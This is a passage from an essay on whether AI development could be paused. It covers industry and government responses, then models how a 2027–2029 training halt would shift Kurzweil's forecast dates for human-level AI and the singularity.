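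Amodei tried to address this in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company agreed to a maximum speed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

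The US government could impose a halt on AI development but has refused. In September Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The people Chalmers met at West Point expected fear of a foreign rival to prevent a halt, and only an agreement between the United States and China would remove that fear. A few days before the accord, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, but by early October they had not agreed to slow down.

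### What a two-year halt would change

Suppose governments did agree, and all progress stopped from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029. How far this would move Kurzweil's dates depends on what happened afterwards. Let M be the original date of a milestone and k the speed of progress after the halt, as a multiple of the old speed. The new date is

2029 + (M − 2027)/k

If k is above 1, progress eventually returns to the original schedule. The table assumes that it then slows to the old speed.

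| Speed after the halt | Human-level AI, originally 2029 | Singularity, originally 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% slower | mid-2031 | mid-2051 |
| Unchanged | 2031 | 2047 |
| 10% faster | late 2030 | mid-2045 |
| 50% faster | spring 2030 | 2045 |
| Twice as fast | 2030 | 2045 |

If progress does not speed up after the two-year halt, both dates come two years later. A speed-up of only 12.5 percent would put progress back on schedule by 2045, although human-level AI would still arrive almost two years late. A slower restart, as might happen with nuclear power after its engineers had retired, would cause a much longer delay than the halt.

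Kurzweil would expect a technology to catch up fully after a halt. In *Singularity is Near Appendix*, he argues that after each recession, including the Great Depression, the economy returned to where it would have been otherwise. Idle factories and unemployed workers can make such a recovery possible because they are ready to start again. A halt in AI would leave similar idle capacity if it covered only the training of new models.

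By the rough shares given earlier, cheaper chips account for a quarter of the growth in training computation, and larger budgets for a little over half. If chips kept getting cheaper during the two-year halt, companies could recover a quarter of the lost growth as soon as training resumed, which would leave them 18 months behind schedule. If they had also kept expanding their data centres and budgets, they would be only about five months behind. A ban on training that let construction continue would therefore delay AI by much less than the length of the ban.

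Such a halt could still be useful, since researchers would have two years to work on safety with the models they already had. But after it ended, people would have less time than usual to react to each new model, because the delayed progress would arrive quickly.
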